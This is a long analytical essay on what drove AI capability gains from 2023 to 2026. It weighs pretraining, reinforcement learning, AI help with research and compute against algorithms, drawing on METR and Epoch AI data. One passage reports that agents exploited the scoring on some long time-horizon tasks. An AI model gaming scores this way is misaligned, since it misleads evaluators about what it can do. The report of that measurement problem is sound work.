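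tmychow looked for a case where only pretraining changed and chose Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so its methods had little time to improve. Extending their trend to GPT-4.5, on the assumption that it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, gives benchmark scores at or slightly below those it achieved. This is a sensible approach, and it supports the view that pretraining was still working. But it measures what pretraining adds to models without long reasoning training. In the invented example, that is the 10 points and not the 25.

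Distillation makes the labels "pretraining" and "RL" unreliable. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller base model on solutions written by their larger model after RL. The smaller model then scored 86.2% on the 2024 AIME, about 14 points more than it had reached through its own RL. The extra points came from the larger model's pretraining and RL. If a developer adds a reasoning model's solutions to the pretraining text of its next base model, gains from the earlier RL will look like gains from better pretraining.

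Developers have the base models, the RL tasks and the training software, so they could run the missing comparisons:

- Apply the old and new RL recipes to both the old and new base models, which would fill in all four scores of the invented example.
- Run RL on one base model with 1, 10 and 100 times the compute, keeping the tasks and algorithm fixed.
- Hold RL compute fixed and change the algorithm, then the tasks. Without this, better methods look like returns to compute.
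- Test every version at the same series of token budgets, and make the older chat models work for as long as the reasoning models do.
- Pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with text written by earlier reasoning models and one without it.
- Score all of them on subjects for which the developer has built no RL tasks.

Running the full set of comparisons at frontier scale would be very expensive, because the first alone needs four large RL runs, only one of which would produce a model worth selling. Developers probably run much of the set on small models before a large run. Those results would be more informative than anything outsiders have, but they might not hold at full scale, since some methods help only in large runs.

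## Did progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

Outsiders can't rerun a lab's training with one factor changed, but they know when each model came out and how it scored. If RL and longer thinking added as much as the same-loss comparisons suggest, the best scores should have started rising faster around September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. They did start rising faster, but on one of the two main measures this happened too early to match the arrival of reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models also seems to have sped up again in late 2025, and people disagree about why.

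### Dating the break

Analysts usually look for a break by fitting two straight lines to the record scores, one before and one after a break date, and choosing the date that leaves the smallest errors. On ECI, Epoch AI puts the break in April 2024, and the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

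A 40% speedup shortens the original doubling time from seven months to five. Later estimates are shorter. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's fit as of October 2026 at one doubling about every 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

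The longest time-horizon estimates are unreliable. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agents had exploited the scoring. METR also lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0 after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. That correction equals about a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress, so it affects model rankings more than the trend.

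ECI gives nearly the same pace. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year works out to one doubling every 130 days.

The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people build benchmarks in response to the models they have. Both measures could therefore show an acceleration in 2024 because of how the benchmarks were built, even if progress did not speed up.

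### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and scores on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date. Another used two unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, which allowed for a sudden jump and a change of slope.

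A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each one to the data up to some date, measured the error over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then dropped observations to see whether the ranking changed.

On ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two unconnected lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on each individual measure, so the test is good evidence of a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size or shape.

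The jump is easiest to see at DeepSeek, which released R1 less than a month after its chat model V3. V3 scores 133.1 on ECI and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, so better pretraining can't explain the 6.6-point gap.

WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, and a single straight line fits its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. This is plausible, but a reasoning model can still think at length before each attempt, so one might have expected a jump anyway. Long reasoning may help less when a model can't freely test its ideas on strange data. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

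If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the speed-up partly reflects which skills developers chose to train. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. But these results can't show whether judgment improved more slowly after 2024, because METR has no comparable scores for earlier models.

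### Why does ECI bend before o1?

April 2024 is five months before OpenAI previewed o1. Taken at face value, the date means that reasoning models didn't start the acceleration.

The way trend lines are fitted is part of the reason the speedup could appear to start in spring 2024, before reasoning models arrived in September. Straight lines fitted to the record-setting scores that Epoch AI lists are about 5 points apart in September 2024, with reasoning models on the higher one. The higher line rises 14 points a year and the lower one 6, so they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A fit whose two lines have to meet can't include a jump, so it reaches the higher scores by starting the steeper line early. The same effect should have moved METR's date earlier too, which suggests that neither date is precise to within a few months.

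But the non-reasoning models also sped up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a steep one. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so the first year may look flat partly because that score is too high.

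Developers may have been using RL on checkable tasks before they trained models to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time, and some people immediately suspected that Anthropic had used RL this way, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. But the model also predicted text better than Claude 3 Opus, which could explain its programming skill instead. The last few non-reasoning models came out after o1-preview, so their developers could have trained them on text written by reasoning models.

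The early date of the speed-up is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as its main cause. The year of rapid gains in non-reasoning models is stronger evidence that something else contributed.

### One speed-up per company

The trend in the best score mixes several companies because the leader changes. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break was OpenAI's, whose models began improving faster and overtook everyone else's. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled and they then caught up. On this account, each company sped up once, and the later break could be due to Anthropic adopting large-scale RL.

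Epoch AI's scores give a rough check:

| Developer | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22 |

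The table leaves out OpenAI's 14-point jump from GPT-4o to o1. The pattern broadly matches nostalgebraist's description, although OpenAI's slope started low and rose by much more than a factor of two. Starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022 would raise OpenAI's first figure to between 4 and 5.

The argument fits less well with Anthropic's release of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 rather than late 2025. It holds only if Anthropic's later use of reasoning RL was much larger than this first one, and Anthropic has not published the RL compute figures needed to check that.

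OpenAI's progress may also have sped up a second time. Its best score rose 7.6 points in the ten months from o1 to GPT-5 Pro, or about 9 points a year, and then 11.4 points in the six and a half months to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 21 a year. If the speedup is real, both companies accelerated in late 2025, probably for a shared reason. But the error bars are wide enough that the rate may not have changed. With GPT-5 Pro at the top of its interval and GPT-5.5 Pro at the bottom, the later rate falls to 12 points a year, which is consistent with steady progress since o1.

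Todd found that combining companies had a similar effect on revenue growth. The frontier companies' total revenue grew faster each year from 2024 to 2026, while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

### AI help as the cause of the later break

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data.

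The public evidence for this acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a part when it began in late 2025.

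The 1.4 figure is what we would expect if nostalgebraist is right. Progress in OpenAI's models had already sped up before October 2025, so adding them raises the earlier rate and shrinks the apparent change. Alternatively, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. RL could still explain it, because Anthropic could have kept its total training compute on the old trend while moving a growing share of it from pretraining to RL. METR may have seen enough internal data to rule this out, but readers can't tell because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

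Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' work by about 10 to double the pace of progress. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. The estimate assumes that progress comes about equally from compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up methods by some factor takes the square of that factor in researchers' work. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets 4 to 9 times as much work, then raises the estimate to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

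Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the tenfold gain in researcher productivity needed to explain the faster progress. But self-reports are weak evidence, and anyone who doubts that AI helped that much has a reason to look for another cause. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress did speed up, so if AI's help was small, either each unit of research effort now yields more than people thought or some other input, such as hiring, grew faster. A newly scaled method like RL would be a natural example of effort yielding more.

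dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. With a separate jump for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger line of models, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay thinks that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would favour AI help, since help should grow as the models improve. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mention hiring as a major factor, and another prefers an explanation other than AI whose details Anthropic redacted.

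If the cause is the late arrival of large-scale RL, Anthropic's scores should follow one new slope that stays roughly straight and later flattens. If the cause is AI help, the curve should keep steepening at any company that uses similar tools as heavily. About a year of scores, most with error bars of two or three points either way, is too little to choose between the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

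### Was it a one-time catch-up?

If RL caused the speed-up, it may not last. Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole training budget, so capabilities would improve quickly while RL caught up and more slowly afterwards.

Progress could slow sharply once RL compute grows no faster than the rest of the budget. Suppose pretraining and everything else add 6 ECI points a year, as they did before, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 2.7. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it adds about 8 points a year, for a total of 14, the observed rate. If its growth then slows to fourfold a year, matching the rest of the budget, it adds 1.6 points and the total falls to 7.6. That is slightly above the old rate because RL still contributes.

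Two years of doubling every 129 days would multiply the time horizon by about 50, compared with 11 at the old pace of doubling every seven months. Even if progress then returned to its earlier speed, the time horizon would stay about 15 months ahead of the old trend.

This hypothesis implies that the slowdown should have begun by now, at least for some companies. If RL compute started at 0.1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 and grew tenfold every four months, it would have matched pretraining in September 2025, and xAI had already reported that the two were roughly equal for Grok 4 that July. Yet the best ECI score rose 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025 and kept the same pace through June 2026. AECI has risen faster since October 2025, and METR's time horizon was still growing exponentially in November 2026. The simple version of the hypothesis, which predicts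 a slowdown in 2026, has failed so far.

The argument is still plausible if the dates differ between companies. If Nesov's guess about Anthropic's pretraining is roughly right, the company still had room to scale up RL on Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. dprkay suspects that RL's share may now be too high to double again. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of them is closer to the truth about its newest models.

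OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, so new gains from pretraining could also have hidden a fading boost from RL by keeping the capability trend straight. AI help with research could have had the same effect.

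## Why did OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026 not show up in capability scores?

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell several times as far between February and November 2026 as it had in the almost three years since GPT-4, yet the capability indexes kept rising at roughly the same pace as before. If predicting text better makes a model more capable, the indexes should have risen faster. Either the loss figures mean less than they seem to, or another source of gains weakened just as pretraining recovered.

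### The curves in 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, excluding one unreleased model. On these lines, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop over the next nine months would have taken more than five years. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll.

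GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, so it gave the correct next token a probability of about 47% on average, compared with 40% for GPT-4. OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. Anthropic's losses, which are on a different scale, fell much less sharply. 凤凰网 lists them together with scores on AECI, and dates Fable 5.2 to September although Anthropic announced it in November:

| Model | Date (2026) | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | AECI |
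|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 0.250 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November (announced) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |
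| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased | November | 0.732 | Not known |

After Anthropic published these figures, METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less distinctly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had been less flat before then.

How much Anthropic's loss curve steepened depends a lot on which models are included. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by 0.022 a year, or 0.031 if Fable 5.2 is dated to September. Including the unreleased November model raises the rate since Mythos Preview to 0.043 a year. A company can measure an unreleased model months before customers get it, so adding one to the end of a series of released models exaggerates the recent slope. That is a good reason to leave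 such models out, as METR did with OpenAI's.

### A break in loss and none in the scores

METR compared OpenAI's curve with two capability measures, ECI and its own METR Capability Index (MCI), described in the November report by Kinniment and colleagues. Neither shows a break in early 2026. METR had reason to expect one because it thinks a base model's loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence. ECI does show an earlier break, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, but OpenAI's loss was flat at the time.

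Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's models make the mismatch easy to see:

| From | To | Time | Fall in loss | Gain in AECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 11 months | 0.002 | 22 | 24 |
| o3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 months | 0.141 | 27 | 17 |

The first row includes the one-off jump to reasoning models, so the slower pace in the second row is not very surprising. The small size of the second gain is harder to explain. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a 0.141 fall in loss should have added 50 points by itself, but OpenAI's models gained only 27 points in total, including any gains from nineteen months of work on RL.

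A modest speed-up could be too small to detect in the scores. If each score is uncertain by 3 points, the pace over seven months is uncertain by about 7 points a year, half of the 14 points a year that ECI has gained since the first reasoning models. There is also weak evidence that OpenAI's pace did rise. Anthropic's score of 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra is 14.7 points above the 161.7 that Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro in April, a pace of about 25 points a year. But the two scores come from different indices, which don't always give the same model the same score.

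### Did better base models take over from longer answers?

In a note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that ECI and MCI mix two abilities. The first is the strength of the base model, which loss measures. The second is how effectively a model turns additional output tokens into better results, which can improve while loss barely moves. Both indexes let a model use output tokens flexibly, so progress on either ability raises the score. METR thinks the balance between them has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. It presents this as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its reports.

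In an example with invented numbers, OpenAI's capability scores rise 14 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points come from better use of long answers and 2 from better base models. In 2026, each contributes 7. Pretraining loss starts falling much faster in 2026, but capability scores keep rising at the same rate.

This explanation requires the gains from long answers to shrink at about the same time, and by about as much, as the gains from pretraining grow. Some of that would be coincidence, but perhaps not all. A developer that puts more of its chips into pretraining has fewer left for RL, and by 2026 another tenfold increase in RL took a substantial amount of compute. The gains also overlap, because a model that already answers a question correctly in a few tokens gains nothing on that question from getting better at long reasoning.

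If METR's idea is right, OpenAI's scores on tests that allow only short answers should be nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then rise steeply. No one seems to have published such a series. 凤凰网 reports that, by Kaplan's account, OpenAI's models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, which fits the idea. The UK AI Security Institute's results are weak evidence against it. Among models released in the year to spring 2026, task length grew about 60% faster with a large token budget than with a small one. If models had stopped getting better at using extra tokens, the gap between the two budgets should have stopped widening. However, the institute's data cover several companies and end too early to settle the question for OpenAI.

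Scores may also lag behind loss because developers need time to learn how best to train a new base model after pretraining. Anthropic's unreleased August model had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2, which came out later, had almost the same loss, 0.237, but scored 3.6 points higher. Kaplan's figures don't show whether the two share a base model, so this is weak evidence at best. If lag is the explanation, OpenAI's scores should rise faster in 2027 even if its loss stops falling.

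A third possibility is that equal changes in loss don't correspond to equal changes in ECI, so a break in one trend needn't appear in the other. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly, and compares ECI to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind it. This is true, and it is a reason to be wary of converting thousandths of loss into ECI points, as the 50-point figure above does, but it is less convincing as a full explanation. Some of the loss on any text is irreducible, so each further thousandth should be harder to achieve as a model approaches that floor, and should correspond to more ECI points rather than fewer.

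Evidence from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also suggests that lower loss raises scores. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, which together account for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight score rose 13.3 points a year. The rest of the improvement, nearly half, was associated with lower loss. If OpenAI's models followed the same pattern, their scores should have risen noticeably faster in 2026. Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading closed models.

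### Why did loss start to fall faster?

METR's note explains why scores might not break from trend when loss does, but not why loss broke from trend. gw gives the most ordinary explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and used the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates are that the largest runs take three to four months, which would fit into the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

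GPT-5.5 came out at about the right time to be Spud, and its loss is close to GPT-4.5's 0.876. If GPT-5.5 is Spud, two years of saved-up research lowered OpenAI's loss only from about 0.90 to about 0.88, though probably with a model much cheaper to run than GPT-4.5. About four-fifths of the total fall from 0.90 to 0.761 would then have come later, from the scale-ups or newer research. On gw's account, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips, perhaps as early as 2027.

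Larger runs alone can't easily explain the whole fall in loss. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%, so getting from o3's 0.902 to 0.761 takes about 30 times the effective compute, or more if part of the loss is irreducible. If o3's base model used as much compute as GPT-4o, that means at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP without better methods. Josh You of Epoch AI expected no new pretraining run to reach even 10^27 FLOP before 2027. This is a rough check, because the law's exponent comes from small models trained on internet text and may differ for OpenAI's code. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show directly how much of the fall came from scale.

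AI help with research is another possible explanation. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to it, and Davidson takes that report to show that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet limited this gain. But if AI help had caused the break in OpenAI's loss trend, Anthropic's trend should have changed about as sharply. Since Mythos Preview, the losses of Anthropic's released models have fallen at most about one and a half times as fast as before, against roughly seven times at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its staff use agents, how many experiments they run, how much code they change and how its models score on an internal ECI, but none of these measures would show whether agents improved pretraining. AI help may well account for some of the later part of the fall, but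 it does not explain well when the fall began, because a model released in February 2026 was pretrained some months earlier, when coding agents were much weaker.

The remaining possible explanation is that pretraining progress was mismeasured, which would also explain why capability scores didn't speed up. Ord worries that OpenAI measures loss on code and that recent models have trained on more of it. Ivanov's data count against this, at least for open models. He measured loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three measurements agreed closely, and his results changed little depending on which he used.

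OpenAI could settle the question for its own models by publishing the same curve on ordinary prose. It seems to have the data, since overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) quotes the company as calling the code sample its "current main evaluation dataset". Until then, the most likely explanation seems to be a combination of gw's account and some extra help from the code in the training mix. Anthropic's curve is the main reason to look for a cause inside OpenAI, because an industry-wide cause, such as better chips or AI research assistants, would have shown up more clearly in that curve.

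### Do new abilities arrive at particular losses?

Pachocki makes a stronger claim about loss, that abilities appear as it passes certain levels, with effective chain-of-thought reasoning at about 0.91. According to overfeed.news, he says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports his warning that as early as 2027 AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors, faster than people learn to understand and monitor it.

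Each of these levels rests on one or two models from one company. As the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76, OpenAI also changed its RL tasks, the amount of RL, the number of tokens its models could use and the software around them. All of these moved in the same direction over the same months, so RL compute, or simply release date, would track the mathematical results about as well as the loss does. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI has not published the test needed to show that the model's lower loss was what mattered, which would give a base model at 0.90 the same RL and the same budget on the same problems and find that it fails.

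The reasoning example is weaker than it first appears. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, but o1-preview arrived eighteen months later, after OpenAI had trained models to write out long reasoning, so a loss of 0.91 was not enough. It may not have been necessary either. Some of Ivanov's reasoning models have only 8 billion parameters, and their base models probably predict text worse than GPT-4 did. Many small models learn to reason by imitating larger ones, so they don't fully refute the claim, but they make a sharp threshold at 0.91 hard to believe.

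thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched the levels to the abilities after the fact, which is easy to do with a dozen points and a long list of abilities. The window from 0.68 to 0.7 is different, because Pachocki named it in advance. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's unreleased model at 0.732 is two and a half months from 0.70 and four months from 0.68, so its internal models could get there in early 2027. But "transformative" covers a great deal, and the forecast will be hard to mark unless OpenAI says beforehand which abilities it expects. The numbers also mean nothing outside OpenAI, and a new sample of code would move every one of its levels.

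The evidence supports the looser claim that lower loss tends to go with higher ability when other things are equal. Ivanov's straight line fits 19 models well without any thresholds. But ECI may be too coarse to reveal a threshold at the level of unsolved mathematics, because none of its benchmarks requires proving a new theorem of that kind.

### Where pretraining stalled

The claim that pretraining had stalled fits only OpenAI, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Its pretraining loss hardly moved in that time, and its one clear improvement, GPT-4.5, did not become the base of the models that followed. thezvi similarly says that progress in those years came almost entirely from work after pretraining, "at least at OpenAI".

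Better pretraining was available to other developers while OpenAI was getting little from it. Anthropic's flat period lasted only from June 2024 to February 2025, across three Sonnet models that probably shared one base model. By Ivanov's figures, nearly half of open-weight developers' improvement between January 2025 and July 2026 was associated with lower loss. Most of that time overlaps with OpenAI's flat period.

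Models also improved at a nearly constant loss outside OpenAI and after 2025. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5, with a loss only 0.002 lower. But progress in 2026 did disprove the idea that pretraining had reached a limit, since OpenAI cut its loss by about 0.14 in less than a year.

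## Does the older split, with compute doing most of the work, still hold?

It is hard to say why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, because a bigger training run and better training methods both lower it. The same problem makes it hard to divide AI progress as a whole between compute and methods. Ho and colleagues credited physical compute with 58% of the growth in effective compute up to 2023. Most newer figures put compute's share below half. But analysts credit "algorithms" with whatever gains their compute figures don't explain, and since 2024 those figures have left out a good deal of compute.

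### From yearly growth to shares

Suppose that each year a developer trains with four times as much compute and needs a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year. Comparing logarithms, the method behind the 58%, also gives compute's share of this yearly growth. The base-10 logarithms of 4 and 3 are 0.60 and 0.48, so compute accounts for 0.60 ÷ 1.08, or 56%.

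Now let compute double each year while efficiency rises sixfold. Effective compute still grows 12-fold, and a customer would notice no change in the pace of progress, but compute's share is 0.30 ÷ 1.08, or 28%. These factors are illustrative, although fourfold and threefold are close to the rates that Ho and colleagues found before 2023. Compute gets more than half of the credit only when it grows faster than efficiency does:

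| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency grows 3 times | Efficiency grows 4.5 times | Efficiency grows 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 39% | 32% | 28% |
| 3.5 times | 53% | 45% | 41% |
| 4 times | 56% | 48% | 44% |
| 5 times | 59% | 52% | 47% |

So the answer depends on two growth rates, and people disagree about both.

### How fast are methods improving?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute. An innovation, such as better filtering of the training text, shifts the curve, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. The older threefold estimate measured this shift using only pretraining loss.

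The December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues instead fitted 1,324 benchmark scores to a single scale, on which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They then used estimates of frontier models' training compute to statistically separate the gains that came with more compute from the rest. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a roughly sixfold drop each year in the training compute needed to reach the same capability.

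A simplified example shows how such a number arises. If ten times the compute, with methods unchanged, adds 0.4 units, then a rise of 0.55 units is worth 24 times the compute. If developers used only four times as much, better methods must supply the remaining factor of six. But if ten times the compute adds only 0.3 units, the same rise is worth 68 times the compute, and better methods must supply a factor of 17. Only the 0.55 is a measured figure. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to how much compute adds on its own. Ho and colleagues call their result higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. That is fair given the uncertainty, but when compute grows fourfold, raising the estimated contribution of methods from threefold to sixfold makes compute the smaller contributor instead of the larger one.

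Ryan Greenblatt had reached a similar view in May 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* He expected training compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year, since spending was growing 2.6-fold and FLOP per dollar 1.35-fold. He guessed that better methods would multiply effective compute by another 4.5 a year. He raised this from the threefold figure because RL and better data can improve a model's useful abilities without lowering its loss. He also suspected that progress on loss alone had been somewhat slower than threefold for two or three years, which fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve. Together, his two factors give about 16-fold growth in effective compute a year, with 45% of it from compute on a log scale.

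Greenblatt admitted that he had no great method for this estimate and was judging by eye. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since competition programming had improved much more than other areas. He was more confident that most progress in the previous two years had come from methods, and he thought a model trained with GPT-4's compute and 2025 methods would not be much worse than o3. Anthropic later disclosed that some of its frontier models used less than five times GPT-4's compute, which supports his view. A more recent essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, attributes perhaps 20 to 40% of overall progress to larger training runs and extra spending on data combined.

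### Catching up is a different quantity

Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, the paper takes the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them and fits a line through their training compute over time. The slope shows how quickly the compute needed for that level falls. Averaging the slopes in different ways gives the low and high estimates.

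Rerunning the analysis without Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 lowered the higher figure from about 60 to 44 and left the lower one at 16, so those two models don't account for most of the result. Critics had objected that they did, because both used so much compute for their capability that almost any later model matching them would look far more efficient. A related criticism still holds, because the slopes for individual levels ranged from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold, which is too much scatter to support a precise average. MIRI's own overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

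Even a correct catch-up rate does not belong in the table above, because the split between compute and methods concerns how the best models improved. A developer that follows can train on the leader's output and already knows that the goal is reachable, advantages the leader lacks. Catch-up rates matter for how quickly abilities spread to smaller companies. Putting a catch-up rate of 16 into the formula beside fourfold growth in compute would give compute a third of the credit, but that share would not describe progress at the frontier.

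### Whose compute?

The choice of compute figure matters at least as much. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year after GPT-4, so if efficiency grew sixfold a year, compute's share is 47%. But those runs did not always produce the best models. GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic gives 10^26 as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models. By that comparison, compute grew less than fivefold in about three years, or by a factor of at most 1.7 a year. With the same sixfold gain in efficiency, compute's share is 22%.

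The efficiency gain is calculated as whatever compute growth doesn't explain, so changing the estimate of one changes the other. In the simplified example, capability rose by as much as a 24-fold increase in compute would bring. If compute grew 1.7-fold instead of fourfold, methods must have improved 14-fold instead of sixfold, and compute's share of the gain drops to 17%. So if outsiders have overestimated the training compute of the best models, as Anthropic says they have in its own case, they have also underestimated the gains from everything else. The comparison mixes two companies and leaves out Anthropic's largest models, which may be above the ceiling.

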